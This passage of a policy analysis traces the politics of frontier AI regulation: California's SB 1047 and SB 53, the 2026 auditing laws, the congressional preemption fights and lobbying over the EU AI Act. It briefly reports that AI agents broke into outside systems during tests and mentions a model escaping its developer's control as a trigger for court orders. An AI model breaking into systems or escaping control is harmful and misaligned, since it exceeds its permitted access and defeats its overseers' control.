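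The text that reached the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) in June set duties for each stage of a model's life. Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

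Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause such harm and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. From 2028 an outside auditor would have to certify compliance, and a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would accredit the auditors. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10% of the model's development cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The bill also protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were, and provided for a public cluster for researchers, CalCompute.

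### The sponsors' campaign

In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and its sponsors are outside organisations that propose it, help to draft it and organise support. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group that Open Philanthropy helped to fund. Encode Justice is a youth organisation whose donors have included the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay's founder. Economic Security California Action works mostly on incomes and corporate power, and belongs to a network that Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes helped to start.

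The sponsors had a strong ally in the Assembly privacy committee and its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Committee staff opened their analysis of the bill with a passage from an open letter by current and former OpenAI employees, who warned that AI companies have financial reasons to avoid oversight. The staff called the bill's risk assessments "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect. The committee's amendments made the bill stricter, removing an exemption and adding the audits. Hall and Deardorff thought lobbyists should concentrate on allies of this kind.

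Most of the public campaign came later, when the bill was about to reach Newsom or already had. On 9 September 2024, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked him to sign it. More than 120 Hollywood figures, including Jane Fonda and Mark Hamill, published their own letter, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also wrote to him. The employees' letter was probably more informative, because some of its signatories were contradicting their own employers, while an actor risks little by signing. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, supported the bill. The third, Yann LeCun of Meta, opposed it, so legislators could not settle the question by deferring to the most eminent researchers.

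Both sides also commissioned polls. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, surveyed Californians three times and found support rising from about 59% in July to 70% in late August. Its last question described safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described a new state agency and fines of tens of millions of dollars for small start-ups, and found 28% in favour and 46% against. A question's wording does not reverse settled views on a bill, so the gap suggests that most respondents were hearing about SB 1047 for the first time. A governor could have learned from these polls that safety testing sounded sensible to voters, but very little about whether they would remember a veto.

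### The opponents' case

Critics thought the bill would harm open models most, because their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and alter. A developer cannot supervise what strangers do with their copies, so it has a reason to stop publishing if it might be liable for the results. LeCun suggested that the bill would kill open-source AI. The committee's staff replied that developers would need to shut down only the copies they controlled. Lawrence Lessig, a co-founder of Creative Commons, expected the bill to make open models safer and therefore more popular.

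Few start-ups would have reached the $100 million threshold themselves, but many build their products on larger companies' open models and stood to lose if Meta stopped releasing Llama. Investors such as Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz argued on the start-ups' behalf. The AI researcher Andrew Ng wanted the state to regulate specific harmful uses, such as deepfake pornography, rather than the underlying technology.

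OpenAI argued that Congress should write such rules, as Fortune (2024) reported in the week of the Assembly vote. In a letter to Wiener that CoinGeek quotes, Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, worried that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California.

Trade associations opposed to the bill, including the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, lodged formal objections with the committees. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all belonged to TechNet, so a company could be represented among the opponents whatever its own stated position. Investors and founders argued against the bill in public. According to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*, AI companies warned loudly that start-up founders would go to jail, a claim based on the bill's perjury penalty for false statements to the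 state.

Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, and London Breed, San Francisco's mayor, also opposed it. Their opposition made it easier for Newsom, a Democrat, to reject a bill that most Democrats in the Legislature supported.

### Amendments, votes and veto

Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly's appropriations committee on 23 July that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. The company particularly objected to letting the state sue before any harm had occurred and to creating the Frontier Model Division. On 15 August Wiener accepted many of the changes that Anthropic and others had proposed. According to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), the main changes removed the perjury penalty and the Division, and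 replaced the requirement that developers provide "reasonable assurance" with one that they take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. They also exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting an open model.

The bill had required developers to send their full safety protocols to the Division. Removing the Division left no office to receive them, so the amended bill required developers to publish them instead, according to the campaign's own *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Publication later became the core of SB 53.

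The amendments partly persuaded Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. OpenAI announced its opposition the following week. The Senate had passed the original bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it the next day by 30 to 9. Opposing votes in the Senate rose even though the amendments had softened the bill, which suggests that the opponents' campaign had some effect on the Legislature, though far too little to stop the bill there.

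Opponents of SB 1047 needed to persuade only Governor Newsom. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 54 votes in the Assembly, where the bill had passed with 48. The Legislature had not overridden a governor's veto in more than 40 years.

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models and took no account of whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He said it might give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He did not adopt the investors' argument, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve or no role for California in solving it. He promised to work with experts on rules based on better evidence. A supporter of the bill wrote on the blog thezvi that the safeguards Newsom was rejecting mostly amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing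 it and following it.

### The working group and SB 53

Newsom appointed three academics to lead the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June. It recommended that developers disclose more about risks, that the state collect incident reports, and that whistleblowers and independent evaluators have a larger role.

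Wiener built SB 53 around these recommendations. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, as they had SB 1047, and a newer group, the Secure AI Project, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. According to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law*, a news story reposted by meetrajeshwar (2025), Wiener approached the major AI companies directly and worked with the governor's office. Encode told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*).

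Those amendments, dated 5 September 2025, weakened a bill that was already modest. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed them as changes made "to address opposition concerns". Wiener dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. He also raised the annual revenue threshold for the full set of duties from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Developers would now send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of risks from models they use internally, instead of publishing the assessments as the earlier text had required.

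Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in the last weeks of the session. OpenAI did not endorse it, but neither OpenAI nor Meta opposed it publicly. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group remained opposed, and the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it further. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, and the California Governor's Office (2025) announced the signing on 29 September.

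| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Same computing threshold, with full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Publish it, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish it and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | No limit on release |
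| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Computing clusters | Operators must check customers | No duty |
| Whistleblowers and CalCompute | Included | Included, with contractors unprotected |

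SB 53 kept most of SB 1047's proposed disclosure requirements but dropped most of its rules on developers' conduct. Developers now choose their own safety standards, and the state can fine them for departing from those standards or for misleading the public about them. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be subject to all of the law's requirements, so the law relies more on the threat of public embarrassment than on the fines themselves.

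### How far bargaining explains the outcome

The two bills superficially fit Wolton's prediction that reformers' public campaigns accompany ambitious bills and their inside lobbying accompanies compromises. Supporters campaigned publicly for the stricter SB 1047, which was vetoed, then negotiated privately over the weaker SB 53, which was signed. But SB 1047 had already been through private bargaining when the actors and AI employees wrote their letters, so it is not an example of public pressure alone. Nor does anyone know how much either side spent on inside lobbying in each year, and the model is about that spending.

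Newsom's expert group offers a rival explanation. A governor will find it awkward to veto a bill that carries out a report he commissioned, whatever bargaining has taken place. This probably explains why a bill on these lines could pass in 2025, but it cannot account for the details. The group had stressed independent evaluation, but Wiener dropped the audits. It had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, since small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models. The trade associations quoted this warning against SB 53 in their joint letter, but Wiener kept a revenue threshold and raised it. On both points the final text moved away from the experts' advice in favour of developers, large or small, which looks like the result of negotiation.

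The threshold also casts doubt on how much Newsom's stated reasons mattered in 2024. He vetoed SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, then signed SB 53, which put its main duties on a narrower group. Either he changed his mind about regulating by model size, or the burden on developers had worried him more than he admitted in his veto message.

Another possibility is that the companies had changed. Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, such as publishing safety frameworks and reports on new models. Complying would therefore take them little extra work. New York's legislature had also just passed its own frontier bill, the RAISE Act, with penalties of up to $30 million, and companies may have preferred California's version as a model for other states. The industry as a whole had not accepted the bill, since the main trade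 associations were still asking for changes after the September amendments, but a few large developers had decided it was not worth fighting.

That decision fits a different part of Wolton's model, which concerns threats. After 2024 it was clear that AI companies and investors could get a bill vetoed. They did not need to repeat the campaign in 2025, because Wiener had reason to concede in advance. On this reading, the compromise owed at least as much to the opponents' proven strength as to the supporters' skill in private meetings.

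The supporters' losing campaign for SB 1047 may also have created the opening for SB 53. SB 1047 forced Newsom to take a public position, and he wrote in his veto message that California must adopt safety protocols before a catastrophe happened. That statement may have made it harder for him to do nothing the next year. No document shows how he weighed it, and two bills under one governor are too few to separate the explanations fully. The record does rule out the simplest inside-lobbying explanation, that quiet bargaining replaced public conflict, because the conflict came first and set the terms for the bargaining.

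### The 2026 auditing laws

Wiener had twice failed to get audits into law, but on 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that took a different approach to them. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state designate independent verification organisations. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had handled both of Wiener's bills, sets up a register of AI auditors. From January 2029, anyone selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws must be registered. Auditors may not examine a company in which they have a financial interest, or review their own earlier work.

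OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, supported the bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association representing many of the companies that sell AI inside other software, including Microsoft and Salesforce, opposed them. According to *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the Alliance feared that California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

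Critics have focused on how little the laws require. Gizmodo called the bills "industry-approved" and pointed out that the new state commission will write voluntary standards. De Boer, in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, noted that they do not yet ban or audit any model. *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, confirms that no developer needs an audit to do business in the state, and adds that a developer who obtains one may reduce its liability for harm. A company can thus support the laws and decline to buy an audit without losing anything.

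The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for example because it burdens new competitors. That argument applies less to SB 53, which exempts smaller developers from most of its duties. A more plausible worry is that companies back a mild law to prevent a strict one, since legislators who have just passed one law may move on to other subjects.

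Anthropic defended such support in its letter on SB 53. It argued that as models grow more powerful, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and that a law binding everyone removes the advantage of cutting first. The argument is sound for a company that would otherwise maintain its programme at a competitive disadvantage, and it explains why a firm might sincerely want a rule that it already follows. But it applies only to binding rules, so it supports SB 53 better than it supports a register of auditors that developers are not required to hire.

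OpenAI responded to the signing of the 2026 laws by calling on Congress to set mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. On 18 September, Newsom issued an executive order that brought forward some of the two laws' deadlines by about a year. The order also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify. These would be stronger versions of two ideas that failed with SB 1047.

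## The attempts in Congress to override state AI laws

In September 2026, OpenAI repeated a request that technology companies had been making to Congress for more than a year. They want one national set of AI rules that would preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. A single act of Congress could override SB 53 and every state law like it. The companies came closest to succeeding in the summer of 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

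### One national rule, or none

State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). A developer offers the same model in every state, so it has to satisfy all of these laws. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave the example of laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they need to do so (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). A large company can pay lawyers to work out how to comply, but a small one may have to stop serving the difficult states. And if developers build every model to meet the strictest large state's law, legislators in California end up making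 policy for Texans, who cannot vote them out.

Supporters of preemption add that AI is interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate, and that a slower American industry would lose ground to China. CCIA's chief economist has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on his assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

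Many opponents would accept national rules but feared that Congress would remove the states' laws and put nothing in their place. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* called such a step unprecedented. Congress had failed for years to pass a general privacy law or a strong law on children's safety online. Once free of state laws, companies would have less reason to accept a federal law, because any law would be worse for them than none. In *The GOP Bill That Would Unleash AI Is Getting Closer to Passing*, published by the AI Now Institute, a foundation-funded research group, the institute's Amba Kak argued from the experience of social media that governments can hardly ever catch up once harmful business models are entrenched. Other opponents noted that many industries already cope with different state and local rules, and that Congress can learn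 from what states try.

The two sides disagreed most about whether Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law during a freeze. It passed none in the 17 months after the Senate vote, which suggests that the opponents were right to doubt that it would.

### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

In 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank whose donors have included Google, proposed a moratorium on state AI laws. The next year, House Republicans added a ten-year version to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill.

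They chose this bill because of the Senate's rules. Senators can keep debating most bills indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 vote to stop, so in practice most laws need 60 votes. Budget bills can use a procedure called reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. Republicans held 53 seats, so they could pass the moratorium this way without any Democrats. However, the Byrd Rule bars provisions from reconciliation bills if their effect on the budget is merely incidental.

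The House passed the bill in May by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said two weeks later that she had not known the bill contained the moratorium. She threatened to vote against it if it came back to the House with the moratorium still included.

To satisfy the Byrd Rule, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas redrafted the moratorium so that it would have denied a new $500 million fund to states that enforced AI laws. This solved the procedural problem, but the fund was part of a federal programme that pays for rural broadband. Republican senators from rural states now had to worry about their constituents' internet connections as well as their states' laws.

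The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Venture capitalists and trade associations also lobbied for it, as did David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. But Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that Anthropic had lobbied against it, to the White House's annoyance, and that Dario Amodei had attacked it in the *New York Times*.

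State officials supplied much of the opposition. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reports that 40 attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, and legislators from all 50 states objected. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, led the governors' letter. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that her legislature had just passed a law protecting children from AI and would not meet again for two years, so it could do nothing if Congress cancelled the law.

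Child-safety groups lobbied too, and parents whose children had died after being harmed online appealed directly to senators. Musicians and other artists wanted to keep state laws against AI imitations of their voices and faces, such as the one Tennessee passed in 2024. Union leaders joined them, and so did the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank funded mostly by individual donors.

### The compromise and the vote

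Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, was at first one of the moratorium's sharpest critics in her party. On 29 June she agreed a compromise with Cruz that shortened the ban to five years and exempted state laws on child safety and artists' likenesses. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a report that she also hoped Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, would advance her Kids Online Safety Act.

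The exemptions covered a state law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Any duty on a chatbot company is a burden of some kind, so a company could have asked a court to void almost any child-safety law. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group that Open Philanthropy has helped to fund, published an analysis of the wording that night, and advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders on Monday. According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, 130 organisations made the same point in a letter, and Blackburn withdrew her support when Cruz would not remove the phrase.

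Populist conservatives were campaigning at the same time, as Nguyen recounts in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, written for The Verge. Early on Monday, Mike Davis called Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and asked for the first hour of Bannon's daily show, *War Room*. Davis runs the Article III Project, a conservative legal group that does not publish its donors. They spent hours telling viewers to call their senators about what they called "AI amnesty", and Davis later said 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts. Bannon also promised Blackburn his audience's support if she left the deal, while Davis urged Trump and his staff to stay silent.

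Blackburn announced at about 8 p.m. that the compromise was unacceptable. An hour later she filed an amendment to remove the whole moratorium, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell as co-sponsor. Industry lobbyists waited for Trump to endorse the deal publicly, which would have given Republicans a reason to keep supporting it. Cruz said afterwards that Trump had called it a terrific agreement in private, but Trump made no public statement. At about 4 a.m. on 1 July the Senate adopted Blackburn's amendment. Cruz himself voted for it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, voted against it.

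The contest was closer than the 99–1 result suggests. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had already broken with their party, so with Blackburn and all 47 Democrats, the amendment had 50 votes. A tie would have left the moratorium in the bill. Susan Collins of Maine provided the 51st vote, and Woolf names Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as another rebel. Most of the other Republicans seem to have joined once the moratorium was lost, since defending it would have hurt them without any benefit.

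Blackburn's reason for changing her mind is not publicly known. Republican staff and lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis had persuaded her, but her spokesperson disputed this. Her dispute with Cruz over one phrase suggests that the wording mattered a great deal, because she had been content with the deal while she believed it protected children and musicians. Bannon's promise may have made it easier for her to abandon the deal, but leaders of both commerce committees resented her reversal, and IAPP judged that her own bills had become much less likely to pass.

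### Why the coalition won

By Olson's reasoning, the companies should have won, since they were few and each had a great deal to gain. But their opponents were less diffuse than they looked. There are only about fifty state attorneys general, and each loses some of her own power when she can no longer enforce a law. State officials also have salaries, staff and easy access to senators, so they needed no patron and had little temptation to free ride. State governments opposed the override for their own reasons, and members of the public who worried about AI benefited.

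The governors' party mattered as much as their number. Republican leaders could lose only three of their senators on the amendment, and the party was split. Many conservatives distrusted technology companies because they believed social media firms had suppressed their speech during the pandemic and around elections. In Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), Thierer himself named hostility to big technology companies as the deciding factor. The industry's allies in the White House could usually have counted on party loyalty, but Davis could also reach the president directly by text message.

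Baumgartner and colleagues found that defenders of existing law normally have the easier task. The moratorium's supporters had removed part of that advantage by getting the moratorium into the House bill, so opponents had to win a vote to take it out. But the timetable helped the opponents. Trump wanted the bill by 4 July, and Greene's threat put its final passage in the House at risk. A senator who cared mainly about tax cuts therefore had a good reason to drop a provision that might stop them from passing.

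Public salience is harder to judge. Davis's figure of 9,000 contacts is self-reported and averages only 90 per senator. Most voters had probably not heard of a provision that a member of Congress could vote for without noticing. But the callers were people a Republican senator might meet in a primary, and Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, thinks they carried weight because the opposition looked genuine. Monday's events fit Schattschneider's account of a losing side that widens the conflict well, since the populists had lost the private bargaining when the day began and then brought in the public.

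The coalition also had an easy goal, because its members could all support deleting the same few pages even though they wanted different things from AI policy. "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," Kak said in the AI Now Institute's *Why the AI Moratorium’s Defeat May Signal a New Political Era*.

### The AI safety groups' share

Transformer, a newsletter that follows the AI safety movement, gave considerable credit to safety groups, naming LawAI, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. It suggested that Blackburn might not have changed her position without their coalition-building. Americans for Responsible Innovation is a lobbying group led by the former congressman Brad Carson and funded by philanthropic donors.

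Others in the movement claimed less credit. Jason Van Beek, chief lobbyist at the Future of Life Institute, told Nguyen that Davis and Bannon's account was basically right. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the opposition that defeated the provision had essentially nothing to do with the writer's greatest worries.

These accounts are compatible. The safety groups contributed expertise, the kind of help that Hall and Deardorff describe. Blackburn, their ally, had a goal, and specialists told her that the proposed text would defeat it. Child-safety lawyers might have spotted the same flaw, but LawAI did so within hours, when time was short. The groups did not supply her motive, since she had accepted a deal that left catastrophic risk wholly unregulated by the states for five years, and she abandoned it out of concern for children and artists. Transformer's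 editor thought that a moratorium aimed only at laws like SB 1047 would probably have passed. That seems right, since most of the governors, parents and musicians would have had no reason to fight it.

### The defence bill and the executive order

The moratorium's supporters tried again in November 2025, this time by seeking to add it to the annual defence bill, which few members of Congress like to oppose. Much the same coalition resisted. UnHerd (2025) listed Bannon, Hawley and Paul among its members, alongside the governors of California, Florida and Arkansas. Supporters also needed Democratic votes this time, because a defence bill requires 60 votes in the Senate. Congress passed the bill in December without preemption.

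Trump then acted alone. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which cannot itself cancel a state law, because preemption requires an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. The order used three indirect tools, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces what became of them:

- **Lawsuits.** The order told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
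- **Grants.** States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to broadband money left over after the programme had paid for building networks.
- **Agency statements.** The order asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceiving consumers overrides state law. The theory is that a state forces a developer to deceive people if it makes a model alter truthful answers.

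In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group funded by foundation grants and court settlement awards, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

No court had settled the question by late November, but the pressure may still have led Colorado to soften its AI Act. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over the Act, and in May the state replaced it with a milder law based on notices to consumers. Governor Jared Polis had wanted changes since he signed the original in 2024, so the lawsuits were not the only cause.

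The White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia later unseated a state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote. Connecticut's governor, a Democrat, signed a broad AI law despite CCIA's request for a veto. The administration's letters seem to work best on legislators from its own party, and even then they may only delay a bill, since Fiefia plans to reintroduce his.

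### The bills of 2026

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The proposals that followed overrode less state law than the moratorium had and, unlike it, offered something in return.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | What would replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, House version (May 2025) | Most AI laws, for ten years | Nothing |
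| Great American AI Act, draft (June 2026) | Laws on developing AI, for three years | Audits of leading developers twice a year |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | New duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Federal duties on the same three subjects, heavier for larger developers |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Some laws, including SB 53 | Registered outside evaluators, and court orders against a model in extreme cases |
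| FRONTIER Act, planned rewrite (November 2026) | Only laws less protective than the federal one | The July duties, with more incident reporting and new rules for AI that helps to build AI |

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the June draft. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Two weeks later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote that technology companies would use the freeze in court to get other state laws struck down.

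Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act is narrower. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 53, and it does not override state rules that protect minors or govern the people who use AI. This addresses the objections that united the 2025 coalition. It also concentrates preemption where the case for a national rule is strongest, because a catastrophe caused by a frontier model would cross state lines. Fiefia himself would leave such risks to the federal government and child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states.

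Anthropic's draft bill drew more criticism from the company's allies. Congressional offices received it in October, and Politico obtained a copy. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill under which the Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent. The disaster would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do $1 billion of damage, and be caused by a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than under current law.

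Anthropic had opposed the moratorium and endorsed SB 53, so critics saw a reversal. The positions are consistent if the company's objection in 2025 was to preemption without federal rules to replace the state laws. The proposed federal rules may still have been too weak to justify preemption, and Anthropic partly conceded this when its head of federal affairs promised to revise the preemption clause and reconsider the thresholds.

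### Sixty votes

The 2025 coalition preserved the states' laws but did not win a federal safety law. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That month the leading developers signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls and outside auditors.

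November's elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted for a safety bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. If Trump vetoed it, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and about 290 representatives. Reconciliation offers Democrats little help because a duty to test models, like the earlier proposed ban on state laws, has little to do with the budget. The spokesman for Leading the Future, an industry-funded election group, told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV Profit, that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

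Safety advocates can offer preemption in exchange for those votes, but the parties are moving apart on it. On 19 November Trahan outlined the rewritten FRONTIER Act, which would set a floor that states could exceed but not go below, like the federal minimum wage. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says Trahan may go ahead without him. A floor would protect SB 53 wherever SB 53 is stricter than the federal law, but companies would get little relief from having to follow many different laws, and so would have little reason to support the bill.

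Before the election, Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission, had predicted in Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) that a Democratic House and Trump would deadlock. He expected the House to refuse any bill that broadly overrides state laws, and Trump to refuse any bill that leaves them standing. Evan Swarztrauber, a technology policy consultant, thought that preemption limited to safety testing could still pass.

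At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, did not expect one. Schruers expected some movement but doubted it would be comprehensive. States will probably act sooner, since Democrats also won full control of six more state governments in November. Each new state law gives companies another reason to want a federal one, and they may eventually accept stricter duties to get it.

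## The EU AI Act: industry and civil society in Brussels

In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, which gave all 27 member countries the kind of single rulebook that companies want from Congress. Companies have tried to lighten its requirements at every stage, including after it passed. Most of the argument took place in private and concerned technical wording, so the Act is a good test of Culpepper's claim that business does best when few voters are watching.

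### Who writes EU law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts nearly all EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of national ministers, then amend the draft. A few negotiators from the three bodies settle their differences in private meetings called trilogues. The Commission has about 32,000 staff to cover every subject on which the EU legislates, so its officials need companies, academics and campaigners to explain how a technology works and how a rule would affect it. EU policymakers also have weak direct ties to voters. National governments nominate the commissioners, and most members of the Parliament (MEPs) are elected from party lists that cover a whole country or region, so few have anything like a US congressional district whose residents might call their office in large numbers. Public pressure can still help interest groups in Brussels, but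 De Bruycker and Beyers found that it mainly helped those with popular positions and coalition partners.

### Keeping general-purpose models out of the high-risk class

The Commission's draft AI Act, proposed in April 2021, sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few practices, put strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as choosing between job applicants, and left most other uses almost unregulated. General-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 did not fit this scheme, because the same model can write a poem or screen job applications. Legislators had to decide whether the duties should fall on the company that builds such a model or the company that uses it for a high-risk purpose.

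AI developers wanted the Act's duties to fall on the users of their models. Microsoft told the Czech government, which chaired the Council in late 2022, that the Act had "no need" of a section on general-purpose AI, as PYMNTS reported. In September 2022, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper, which Perrigo (2023) obtained under freedom-of-information rules and described in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. The company argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk "by itself", although people could put it to high-risk uses. This is reasonable, since a developer cannot foresee every use of its model. But a firm that buys a model cannot inspect its training data, and would have to answer for flaws that only the developer could find or fix.

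ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and made the question urgent. In March 2023 the two MEPs leading the Parliament's work on the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. By June the Parliament had dropped this idea in favour of a separate category for "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. Developers of these models would have to assess foreseeable risks and, if the models generate content, summarise the copyrighted material used to train them. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported the new category. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups that relies largely on grants from foundations. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its comments.

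MEPs and senior Commission officials record many of their meetings with lobbyists in public registers. In *Byte by byte* (2023), Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group whose donors have included the Open Society Foundations, counted the entries about AI up to the autumn of that year. MEPs recorded 277 meetings, 185 of them (67%) with companies and trade associations and about a tenth with civil society. The business share had been 56% in the previous four years. The busiest month was March 2023, with 67 meetings. Senior Commission officials recorded 97 meetings, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

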